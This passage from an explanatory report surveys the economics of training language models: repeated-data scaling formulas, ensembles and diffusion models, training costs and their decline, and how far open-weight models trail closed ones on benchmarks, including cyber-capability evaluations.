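L = E + A/N^α + B/(U × (1 + R))^β + P × R × N/U

The first three terms are the Chinchilla formula, with every repeated token counted as if it were new. The last term penalises overfitting. It doubles if the model is twice as large or has half as much unique text, because a larger model can memorise a small collection more easily. P was about 0.023 with ordinary settings.

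This formula accounted for 95% of the variation in loss among the models trained on repeated text, compared with 58% for the effective-data formula. A version with four fitted constants in the penalty accounted for 99%. Both versions also fitted Muennighoff and colleagues' data better than the original formula did.

Repeating data starts to hurt when another epoch raises the penalty by more than it lowers the data term. For a model with 250 million parameters and 200 million unique tokens, both versions put that point at about eight epochs. Their estimates differ sharply for larger models. For Llama 3 8B, with 15 trillion unique tokens, the simple version gives about 67 epochs and the detailed one about eight. Neither version is reliable at that scale, because the largest model they are based on had a billion parameters.

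Lovelace and colleagues then tested which formula gives the best advice. With 500 million unique tokens and 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, they trained the model that each one recommended:

| Formula | Parameters | Epochs | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, repeats counted as new | 700 million | 10 | 3.02 |
| Muennighoff and colleagues | 950 million | 7 | 2.96 |
| Lovelace and colleagues | 2.2 billion | 3 | 2.88 |

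The best choice was a larger model with fewer passes, whereas Muennighoff and colleagues had recommended a smaller model with more passes. Lovelace and colleagues traced the disagreement to constants that Muennighoff's team had taken from Hoffmann and colleagues' experiments, which used different training code and a different tokenizer. When Lovelace's team refitted those constants to the runs from Muennighoff's team, the recommendation reversed.

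The question is still somewhat open, because Muennighoff and colleagues had also tested their advice directly, with 25 billion unique tokens and 9.3 × 10²¹ FLOP. Their model had 27% fewer parameters than one sized by the Chinchilla rule and reached a lower loss. Lovelace and colleagues' largest test used about 1/300 as much compute.

The experiment's design also matters. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026) cites a study in which the best number of epochs rose slightly with model size when every model had the same number of tokens per parameter.

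Developers can postpone the harm from repeating text by raising the weight decay, which pulls the parameters more strongly towards zero and makes it harder for a model to memorise its text. In Lovelace and colleagues' experiments, ten times the usual weight decay cut the overfitting penalty by about 70%. It also raised the loss of models that saw their text only once, so it helps only when text is scarce and compute is plentiful. With 250 million unique tokens, the stronger setting began to give a lower loss than the usual one at about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP.

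### Training with more compute than text

In *Pre-training Under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues asked how good a model could get from a fixed amount of text if compute were unlimited. They point out that web text grows by about 3% per year, while the compute that developers use for pretraining grows fourfold.

They started with 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, adding epochs or parameters soon led to overfitting, and the best loss was about 3.75. They improved on this in three steps.

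Larger models kept getting better once weight decay was raised to as much as 30 times the usual value and the learning rate and number of epochs were chosen separately for each model size. A fitted curve suggests that an infinitely large model would reach a loss of 3.43.

Next they trained several models on the same text, each with a different random starting point and order of examples, and averaged the models' scores for each possible next token. An ensemble like this, made of three models with 300 million parameters each, did better than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. One explanation is that a single model learns only some of the useful patterns in a small collection of text, and different models happen to learn different ones.

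Combining the two, with an unlimited number of models of unlimited size, would give an estimated loss of 3.17. The standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match that. The 5.17 is an extrapolation, because nobody can train infinitely many models. The best ensemble actually trained had five models with 1.4 billion parameters each, and the standard method would need 3.75 times as much text to match it.

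Training that ensemble took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP, by the 6ND rule and with the 16 epochs the recipe implies. This is nearly 50 times the compute of the best standard model on the same text.

An ensemble also takes a lot of computation to run, since every member has to process every token. Kim and colleagues reduced this by distillation: they had an ensemble of eight 300-million-parameter models generate text, then trained one new model of the same size on a mixture of that text and the original. The new model kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement and took an eighth of the computation to run.

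The best ensemble also did 9% better on average than the best standard model on three simple benchmarks. The team repeated the experiments with up to 1.6 billion tokens and found a similar advantage. But current frontier models train on about 20,000 times as much text, so it is a large extrapolation to assume that the fivefold saving would persist.

### Predicting hidden tokens

Another way to get more from repeated text is to change what the model predicts. An ordinary language model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token from the ones before it. A second pass through the same text repeats the same prediction tasks, so the model can memorise the correct tokens.

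A masked-diffusion language model instead learns to fill in gaps. Training hides a random share of the tokens, from a few to nearly all, and the model predicts them from the visible text on both sides. The gaps change on each pass, so the model has new ones to fill even when it sees the same page again. To generate text, the model starts with every token hidden and fills them in over several steps.

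*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared diffusion models with ordinary ones under matched settings. When unique text was limited, diffusion models started behind but overtook ordinary ones after enough epochs. In the largest test, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters trained for about 150 epochs on 10 billion unique tokens of Python code and ended ahead of its ordinary counterpart. With more or better text, diffusion models took longer to catch up. Diffusion is therefore more useful when text is scarce than when it is plentiful.

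Researchers disagree about why it works. Ni and colleagues credit learning to predict tokens in any order, using more compute on each token, and the variety from random gaps. They found that adding noise to ordinary models helped but didn't make up the full difference.

*What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes the benefit of diffusion to the random gaps alone. In its experiments, an ordinary model began to overfit after about 10,000 training steps. When the researchers hid random tokens in its input but still had it predict the next token, it stopped overfitting and did almost exactly as well as a full diffusion model. If that result holds more widely, developers could get the benefit without switching to diffusion. The two studies may disagree because they added noise in different ways.

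*Dual-objective training* teaches one model both to predict the next token and to fill in gaps. In *Dual-Objective Language Models*, Samuel and Charpentier (2025) trained 50 models with 470 million parameters each. Each model was trained on 32 billion tokens, counting repeats, in between one and 128 passes through its data. Models that made more passes used proportionally smaller collections. During training, some processors handled next-token prediction while the rest handled gap-filling.

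Purely autoregressive models overfitted at 32 or more passes over the data, but not at 16 or fewer. At 128 passes, with only 250 million unique tokens, the autoregressive model learned fastest and then deteriorated badly. The diffusion model learned slowly but kept improving. The combined model learned quickly and didn't overfit.

The finished model can write text one token at a time, like any other language model, without extra computation. But with 16 or fewer passes over the training text, adding a little gap-filling made almost no difference to its performance as an ordinary language model. Most developers today repeat their text far less than that, so they would gain little from this method until text becomes much scarcer.

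### Who can trade compute for text?

A shortage of text might, by itself, help smaller developers catch up. Anyone can download the public web, and a laboratory with a hundred times more compute than its rivals can't find a hundred times more pages. But it can still benefit from the extra compute by training larger models or ensembles, or by training for longer on repeated text. If these methods work at frontier scale, running out of text won't remove the advantage of a large budget and could increase it.

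Large companies may also have text that others can't get. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold around a quadrillion tokens, most of it outside the public web. Using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half, and training on private messages would be a serious breach of privacy. Paying people to write isn't a realistic alternative for general text. Ten million people typing full-time could produce 70 trillion words a year, but it would cost hundreds of billions of dollars in wages.

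The balance is different for languages with little text. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtered web collections in Basque, Punjabi and Slovenian contain on the order of 100 million tokens. With that much English text, they cut the loss by more than half by using about 7,000 times the compute of the best single-pass model. The total was still only about 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, because the single-pass model had about 7 million parameters. Even Kim and colleagues' best ensemble took less than a five-thousandth of the compute Meta used for Llama 3 8B. A university group could afford to use either method today to build a better Basque model.

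## What does training at the frontier cost, and how fast does the cost of matching it fall?

The final training run of a leading model costs from a few million dollars to several hundred million, and the research behind it usually costs several times more. The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls every year, by a factor of about four on the usual estimates and by much more on some others. More developers can therefore match a model that was recently the world's best, but the richest developers use the same improvements to stay ahead.

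### What the cost of a model includes

The price given for training a model often covers only the final run, which produces the model that people use. Before that run, a developer spends compute on small experiments, synthetic text, failed runs and models it never releases. It also has to pay for researchers and data. In a 2024 analysis of models such as GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, Epoch AI attributed 47–67% of development costs to hardware (including the chips used for experiments), 29–49% to research staff and 2–6% to energy. The breakdown has no entry for data.

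Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated how much of the research compute goes to final runs. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. Denain and Wu estimated the operations in each released model's training and converted them to dollars:

cost = FLOP / (chip's top speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

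Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it reaches in practice. The results were compared with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column is the product of the two before it.

| Company | Period of spending | Research compute | Share on final runs | Cost of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | about $5 billion | 9.6% | about $480 million |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | about $27 million |
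| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | about $32 million |

These shares have wide margins of error. MiniMax's is high partly because of a video generator, Hailuo 02, whose training cost somewhere between $5 million and $51 million. Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the computing operations than of the spending. Still, all three companies spent most of the money on experiments rather than final runs.

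### DeepSeek-V3's $5.576 million

The best-known price for a cheap model is DeepSeek's figure for V3. According to Epoch AI, the final run took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of NVIDIA's H100 made for export to China. DeepSeek assumed a rental price of $2 per hour, which gives

2.788 million × $2 = $5.576 million.

The number of hours is believable. With 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the 6ND rule gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Over that many hours, each chip would average about 3.3 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, which is a third of the H800's top speed in 16-bit arithmetic and 22% of its top speed in the 8-bit arithmetic that DeepSeek used for much of the run. Denain and Wu assume that pretraining achieves 15–35% of top speed. Their assumed rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour would put the cost of the run at $4.2 million to $8.4 million.

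DeepSeek pointed out that the total leaves out earlier research and experiments. It also leaves out salaries and data. If final runs took the same share of research compute at DeepSeek as at the three companies in the table, the research compute behind V3 would have cost between $25 million and $58 million.

Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The quarterly figure is about 1,800 times DeepSeek's, but the ratio is almost useless for comparing the cost of their models. DeepSeek's figure covers one run of one model, while Anthropic's covers three months of computing for the entire company, including experiments, work on several models and answering customers' requests.

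A company that buys its chips pays for them and the building up front, whereas a rental price includes a small share of those costs. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to run. If the owner spreads the $38 billion over five years, using the whole site for a two-month training run costs about $1.4 billion. The owner can then use the site for the next model.

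### What a single run costs now

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the cost of the most expensive known training run over time, using Epoch AI's estimates up to July 2026. The record is now hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times the cost of GPT-4 in 2023. It has roughly doubled each year since then, somewhat slower than the 2.4-fold annual growth Epoch AI measured from 2016 to 2024. Epoch AI expected the largest runs to cost more than $1 billion by 2027.

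Company spending has grown much faster, quadrupling each year at Anthropic and tripling at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If the estimates for single runs are right, most of the growth has gone to experiments and inference. But the leading developers don't disclose what their runs cost, so the most expensive run may be missing from the chart.

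*When will language models be good enough?* (Raffel, 2026) cites leaked financial documents that put OpenAI's training costs at roughly $10 billion, which is also a company total. If a tenth of it went to final runs, as in 2024, those runs cost about $1 billion altogether. Raffel also says that training costs grow fivefold each year, but that is close to estimates of compute growth, and costs should grow more slowly than compute because computing gets cheaper.

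*China's AI models are closing the gap with overseas rivals* (Li, 2026) reports an estimate by the bank UBS that leading Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to train as comparable foreign ones. UBS attributes the difference to smaller models, mixture-of-experts designs with fewer active parameters, and cheaper electricity. The article does not explain how UBS arrived at its estimate.

Denain and Wu's formula allows a rough check of UBS's estimate. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cost $22 million on H800 chips at $2 per chip-hour and 25% utilisation. The extremes of Denain and Wu's assumptions give $12 million and $54 million. The same method gives about $15 million for GLM-5. These figures are at most about a tenth of the record, which is consistent with UBS's estimate, but they leave out post-training, and the models may not be equally capable.

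Over-training, meaning training past the compute-optimal point, adds to the cost of a run, but the extra amount is modest for a small model. By the same formula, training Llama 3 8B would cost about $1.6 million, compared with $0.3 million for the compute-optimal model with the same predicted loss. Most frontier spending therefore goes to something other than over-training small models.

### Reinforcement learning and data

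Estimates based on 6ND leave out reinforcement learning, which has become a larger part of training. All of DeepSeek-V3's post-training took about 5,000 chip-hours, or 0.2% of the total. Seven months later, in July 2025, xAI's launch presentation for Grok 4 showed reinforcement learning using about as much compute as pretraining. Few developers publish this split, so there is no reliable figure for reinforcement learning's share across frontier models today.

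Reinforcement learning also costs more per operation, because the model has to generate many attempted answers, which leaves chips waiting for data from memory. Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 5–20% of their top speed during this stage. If reinforcement learning made up a fifth of a model's training operations, and chips ran at 10% of their top speed during that stage and 25% during pretraining, it would account for 38% of the training cost. A figure for pretraining alone would leave that share out.

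Developers disclose even less about what they pay to license text or to have people write and label examples. At the largest laboratories these payments are probably small compared with spending on compute and researchers, but using text can also lead to legal costs. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement is about 270 times the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run.

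### Why a fixed capability gets cheaper

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) attributes the fall in cost to two improvements. Better hardware performs more operations per dollar, and more efficient algorithms need fewer operations to reach the same performance.

The performance per dollar of chips used for machine learning has doubled about every two years, or grown 1.4-fold per year. For algorithms, the usual estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which compared over 200 language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold per year. Multiplying the two rates gives a fall of about 3.9-fold per year in the cost of reaching a given performance.

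Two older examples fit this rate fairly well. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet photographs cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a 3.8-fold fall per year. GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, which would be a 3.2-fold fall per year.

### Three times a year or sixty?

Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. Besides the estimate of about 3 times a year, another is about 6 times, with a range of 1 to 50, and estimates for catching up with an earlier leading model run from 16 to 60 times. The table shows what matching a $100 million model would cost at each rate, assuming hardware also improves 1.4-fold a year.

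| Algorithmic gain per year | Cost after one year | Cost after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $24 million | $5.7 million |
| 6 times | $12 million | $1.4 million |
| 16 times | $4.5 million | $200,000 |
| 60 times | $1.2 million | $14,000 |

The last row is hard to believe over two years, because a rate measured over a few months, when a new technique has just spread, may not continue for long.

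The estimates also measure different things. *Algorithmic progress in language models* measures how well models predict text. Catch-up estimates measure how little compute a later model needed to match an earlier leading model's score. The later developer can use better data and post-training, and can often train on the outputs of stronger models. Its compute figure excludes the compute others used to train those stronger models.

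The estimated catch-up rate depends heavily on how much less compute the later model used. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the best open-weight model trails the closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. If a developer matches a leading model after seven months with a tenth of the compute, the compute required falls by a factor of 10^(12/7), or about 52, per year. With a third of the compute, the factor is 3^(12/7), or less than 7. Outsiders rarely know the compute used for closed models to within a factor of three, so they can't measure the rate precisely.

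Even estimates that agree may do so by accident. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post, finds that of three estimates putting progress at about 3 to 4 times a year, two concern training and the third concerns the cost of running a model. According to Epoch AI, changing some of the assumptions behind these estimates can shift the result by almost a factor of ten. Epoch AI also suggests that most of the measured progress may come from better data rather than better algorithms in the strict sense. That would favour smaller developers, since they can download a well-filtered data set as easily as anyone else.

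### Do the gains need large scale?

A new method may help a large training run much more than a small one. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, call such methods compute-dependent and those that help equally at any scale compute-independent. If most progress is compute-dependent, a developer with a small budget benefits less from it than the usual estimates imply.

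Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency that *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated for 2012 to 2023. They took a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the modern components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the changes together, including the switch from the older LSTM network to the transformer, reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying their separate effects would have predicted a factor of 21.7, so multiplying separately measured improvements exaggerates progress.

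They then trained both kinds of network at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times more efficient than the LSTM at a fairly high loss and 29 times more efficient at a lower one. The advantage grows because the transformer's loss falls faster with compute. If the avoidable part of the loss falls as C^−a for the old method and C^−a′ for the new one, the efficiency gain grows as

C^(1 − a/a′)

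where C is the compute the old method would need. If that exponent were 0.25, for instance, a method worth 10 times in a small run would be worth 100 times in a run with 10,000 times the compute.

Extrapolating to the compute of notable models in 2023, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer made training 352 times as efficient. Switching from Kaplan and colleagues' split between data and model size to Hoffmann and colleagues' multiplied efficiency by another 3.7, and all other algorithmic changes multiplied it by only 2.6. The combined gain is about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times per year. For a tiny run of 10¹⁶ FLOP, they estimate a gain of only about 20 times, which is less than hardware contributed over a similar period.

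This also makes the rate of progress depend on the model used as the baseline. A mixture-of-experts transformer seems to become 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, but only because developers train larger models each year. It stays about twice as efficient as an ordinary transformer, so the rate of progress relative to that baseline is zero.

The study extrapolates very far from its experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million parameters. The LSTMs might also have done better with better settings. The study tested no data sets and covers progress only up to 2023. *Algorithmic progress in language models* attributes only about a fifth of the total gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, to the transformer, compared with 72% in this study.

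If the result holds, it matters most to individuals and university groups. A company that trains a model with 10²⁴ FLOP already gets the transformer's full advantage, so scale dependence doesn't stop DeepSeek from matching last year's best American model. Someone with $1,000 is less likely to match it, however, because the advantage is smaller at the scale they can afford.

### The access effect and the performance effect

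Pilz and colleagues argue that falling costs have two consequences. The access effect is that more developers can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a more capable model, which also helps the richest developers.

Suppose the cost of training a model to a given capability falls fourfold each year, and a new capability first appears in a model that cost $1 billion. A company with $50 million could train a model with that capability after about 2.2 years, and a research group with $1 million could do so after about five. But after 2.2 years, $1 billion buys what would have cost $20 billion at the start, and after five years it buys what would have cost $1 trillion, so a leader that still spends $1 billion stays ahead of both.

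The example assumes that budgets stay constant, that everyone learns of new methods at once, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that leaders have increased their spending faster than others and may keep their best methods secret, both of which widen the gap. Releasing a model's parameters narrows it, because everyone gets the capability immediately, whatever their training budget.

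The value of a lead depends on the task. Some abilities appear quite suddenly once a model is good enough, and the leader may then have a monopoly on them for a while. Other tasks have a ceiling. By the early 2000s, programs could read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy, which left almost no room for improvement. At a ceiling, greater efficiency no longer improves the leader's results (the performance effect), but it still lets smaller developers reach the same level for less money (the access effect), so they catch up. But in share trading or a court case, a slight advantage over an opponent can be worth a great deal even when both sides are close to the ceiling.

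Falling costs also spread dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks. Pilz and colleagues expect the largest developers to discover most of these first, which would give governments some time to prepare before other developers' models have them too. The largest developers could meanwhile use their better models for defence, although this may not work where attacking is much easier than defending.

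### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the lead itself will shrink. They compare a leader whose spending on training grows 3.57-fold per year with a "meek" developer who always spends $1,000. Both benefit equally from better hardware (1.4-fold per year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold). After t years, the difference in their losses is

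A × (3.92^t × C₀)^−α − A × (14^t × C₀)^−α

where C₀ is the compute that $1,000 buys at the start, about 10²⁰ FLOP. The meek developer's effective compute grows 3.92-fold per year and the leader's 14-fold. With α = 0.155 and A = 1,070, the gap at first widens, because the leader is buying more compute while compute still lowers the loss a lot. It peaks after 3.3 years and then narrows. By then the leader has little avoidable loss left to remove, while the meek developer can still make large gains.

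This argument assumes that algorithmic progress helps a $1,000 run as much as a huge one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which shares three authors with *Meek Models*, casts doubt on that assumption. A 20-fold gain from 2012 to 2023 is only about 1.3-fold per year. The table's last column repeats the calculation with that rate for the meek developer and the leader's rate unchanged.

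| Years | Leader's spending, relative to the meek developer's | Loss gap, equal progress | Loss gap, slower progress for the meek developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 45 times | 0.20 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 580 times | 0.19 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.09 | 0.32 |

The 20-fold figure comes from runs that used a ten-thousandth of the compute that $1,000 buys here, so the truth probably lies between the two columns. The gap eventually closes in both cases, but much later if progress is slower.

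A gap of 0.09 is also larger than it sounds. Chinchilla clearly outscored Gopher with a predicted lead less than a third as large, though other changes may have helped. *Meek Models* proposes measuring the gap by how many tokens of text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts better, with a 5% chance of error. By its formula, the observer would need about 13 tokens when the gap is widest and 30 after ten years, which is still only a couple of sentences.

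*Meek Models* predicts faster convergence for people who only run models. Developers often offer last year's capability at a much lower price, and someone who can afford to run the best model has no gap left to close. In 2025 data, the gap on the MMLU-Pro exam between the best model overall and the best model costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens had shrunk a lot. In the study's comparison by parameter count, a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap looked constant or possibly growing.

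Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson also acknowledge that their argument is limited to models that learn to imitate a fixed body of human text. Reinforcement learning and synthetic data can teach a model things that no human text contains, and it is unclear whether returns diminish in the same way with these methods.

### Which gaps close?

A follow-up paper, *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), shows that convergence depends on how one measures capability. If a measure has an upper limit, the gap always closes in the long run because both developers approach that limit. Exam scores, for example, cannot exceed 100%, so they must eventually converge, whether or not the models become equally useful.

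If a measure has no upper limit, the gap closes only when the measure grows extremely slowly, more slowly than log(log C). For a measure that grows in proportion to log C, the gap after t years is proportional to

log(14^t) − log(3.92^t) = t × log(3.57)

which keeps growing for as long as the leader outspends the follower at that rate.

The same ability can often be measured by accuracy or by the length of task a model can complete. METR, which tests AI systems, uses task length: it measures how long a task takes a human when the model completes it half the time. Suppose a task consists of separate steps and the model fails each one with probability ε. It then has a 50% chance of completing a task of about 0.69/ε steps. A model that gets 99% of steps right can manage about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right can manage about 690, so a difference of less than one percentage point in accuracy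 becomes a tenfold difference in task length.

Someone who checks a coding assistant's work every few minutes will care mainly about accuracy, and will soon see little reason to pay for the best model. A user who wants to leave the assistant alone for a week will care about how long a task it can complete. Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute, so this second user will depend on developers with very large budgets for a long time.

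Even when a gap eventually closes, it may widen for years first. Fogelson and colleagues' results describe the distant future and give no date for convergence.

### How the two arguments fare in 2026

Recent data strongly support the access effect. Arcee, a company with about 30 staff, trained Trinity Large in 33 days on 2,048 chips with a budget of roughly $20 million, according to Mint, an Indian business newspaper. That is less than a twentieth of what OpenAI spent on final training runs in 2024. Trinity Large still trails Anthropic's and OpenAI's models on many benchmarks, as the performance effect predicts.

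The leaders' spending has also grown about as fast as *Meek Models* assumed. Its figure of 3.57-fold per year is between the growth rates of compute spending at OpenAI and Anthropic. The largest single training runs have grown more slowly, which should make the gap smaller than the formula predicts.

The scores of small and large models converge most visibly on tests where the best scores are close to the maximum. Zhang and colleagues estimate that the best models with 13 billion parameters now score so high on hard maths that larger models can barely do better, but that larger models still have a clear lead on MMLU-Pro. The shrinking gap in maths supports the diminishing-returns argument for that test, but it can't show that a small model would do as well on harder maths.

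Models still seem to have room to improve at ordinary office work. In late 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own staff, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. As long as the best models fall short, a better one is worth paying for, and developers with large budgets can gain from spending more.

Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue an especially important measure because it shows whether further spending pays for itself, but it is a poor measure of capability. UBS estimates that Chinese developers often charge 10–20% of foreign prices, so their share of revenue could be much smaller than their share of use. Anyone can also run an open-weight model without paying its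 developer, and revenue doesn't capture that use.

Raffel thinks demand for ever-better models may level off. He compares them to passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster because few travellers would pay for supersonic flight, and he argues that recent open-weight models are already good enough for many tasks. If most users come to agree, the leading developers could keep their technical advantage but struggle to pay for it.

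The leading developers may also find it hard to keep increasing their spending. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. Anthropic's spending is growing faster than that, which is possible only if it takes a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) reports that the largest laboratories plan infrastructure costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, far more than their profits, but concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. If spending levels off, leaders would keep the head start that Pilz and colleagues describe, but the gap in compute would stop growing, and smaller developers would catch up sooner on any task where performance has an upper limit.

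## How do developers with smaller budgets catch up, and how far behind do they stay?

In 2026 the best open-weight models have been about four to eight months behind the best closed ones on most measures, and up to ten months behind on tests with private questions. Developers with less money can get that close by training a rival model, distilling a stronger one or downloading one someone else has trained. Only the first requires them to pay for pretraining.

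### Training, distilling and downloading

A developer can pretrain a rival model from scratch, as Arcee did with the $20 million Trinity Large. This requires chips, text and experienced researchers, but not anyone's permission.

In distillation, a developer takes an existing model, either its own or a downloaded one, and trains it on the outputs of a stronger model. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the research behind those outputs. The developer has to be able to query the stronger model, so it can't learn from one that its owner keeps private.

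Someone who downloads an open-weight model copies its parameters and pays only for inference, without creating a new model. Many users skip the download and buy access from companies that host the models. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten models that processed the most tokens on OpenRouter in August 2026 were open-weight. This count covers only requests sent through OpenRouter, which passes them on to many developers' models, so it excludes usage bought directly from OpenAI or Anthropic.

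One company may do all three. DeepSeek and Alibaba pretrain their own models, release many of them for download and, according to Anthropic, distil its Claude models. We therefore can't tell from a measured lag how much of the catching up came from distillation.

### How large is the gap?

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026, the best open-weight model was on average four months and 8 points behind the best closed one. In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated the gap at three months and about 7 points.

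The gap changes with each release. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser and campaigns for open models, used Epoch AI's scores to calculate that the gap was only 5 points on 1 September 2026. By mid-September, Epoch AI had scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 166, two points above any other model, so the gap had probably widened again.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found a longer lag. It tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro in April 2026 and put the model about eight months behind the frontier.

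Several groups have measured how well models find and exploit weaknesses in software. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese developer Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. The institute also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In that simulation, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older.

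AISI concluded that the lag was four to seven months, down from six to ten for open-weight models released in most of 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the strongest open-weight model in this field at its release, though well short of the best closed ones. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports a study of 291 tasks that put the lag at 5.7 months. Epoch AI published the latest estimate, six to seven months, in October 2026.

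A model can lead in one field and trail badly in another. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot introduced in July 2026, had beaten the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites). But a preliminary assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks.

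### How to calculate a lag in months

For each day in the period, Epoch AI finds the best open-weight model available and the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. The time between the two dates is that day's lag, and the headline figure is the average lag over all days.

Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.6 on the index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from 18 November 2025, scores 153.5. Closed models had therefore passed Kimi K2.6's score five months before its release. No open-weight model had scored higher by 28 May, so by then the lag had grown to more than six months.

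The headline figure is shorter because Epoch AI uses a more lenient test. It recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counts an open-weight model as caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of the recalculations. A model that is probably worse can therefore count as caught up, and noisier scores make the lag look shorter. When Epoch AI required the open-weight model to score higher outright, the average lag rose from four months to six.

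The gap in points also supports the longer estimate. Epoch AI compares a gap of 8 points to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. CAISI's estimate of eight months is therefore closer to Epoch AI's than it first appears.

Mozilla calculated from METR's data on how long a task models can complete that open-weight models lag closed ones by about 4.4 months. It estimates that this task length doubles every 5.5 months for closed models, so in 4.4 months it grows by a factor of 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74. If the best open-weight model can complete seven-hour tasks, the best closed model can therefore complete tasks of about twelve hours.

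### What benchmarks may hide

Developers can train on questions that resemble a public test, or on the questions themselves. *How far behind are open models*, a forum post from 2026, examined this by comparing nine public benchmarks with eight private ones. For each benchmark, it measures the time between a closed model first reaching a certain score and an open-weight model doing the same. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, for example, and DeepSeek's R1 reached several of the same scores 4.3 months later.

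Open-weight models lagged closed ones by about four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones. The post suggests that open-weight developers filter test questions out of their training data less carefully, or tune their models more closely to the tests. It speculates that the gap in real work is larger still, because big closed developers learn from more business customers.

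Some biases could make the gap on private tests look too large. Testers often run Chinese models through other hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and those companies' software may make the models perform slightly worse. The closed developers also had some access to two of the private test series. For instance, OpenAI had access to problems from FrontierMath, a research-level maths benchmark. The public and private sets also contain different benchmarks, so part of the difference may come from what they test.

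The post also finds that the gap has grown since R1 appeared in January 2025, whereas AISI found that it had narrowed in cyber tasks. Both results can be right, because the post's result covers many subjects and AISI's covers only one.

GLM-5.3, released in August 2026, shows the risk of relying on a single test. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known software weaknesses, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But Epoch AI's broader cyber index puts it six to seven months behind.

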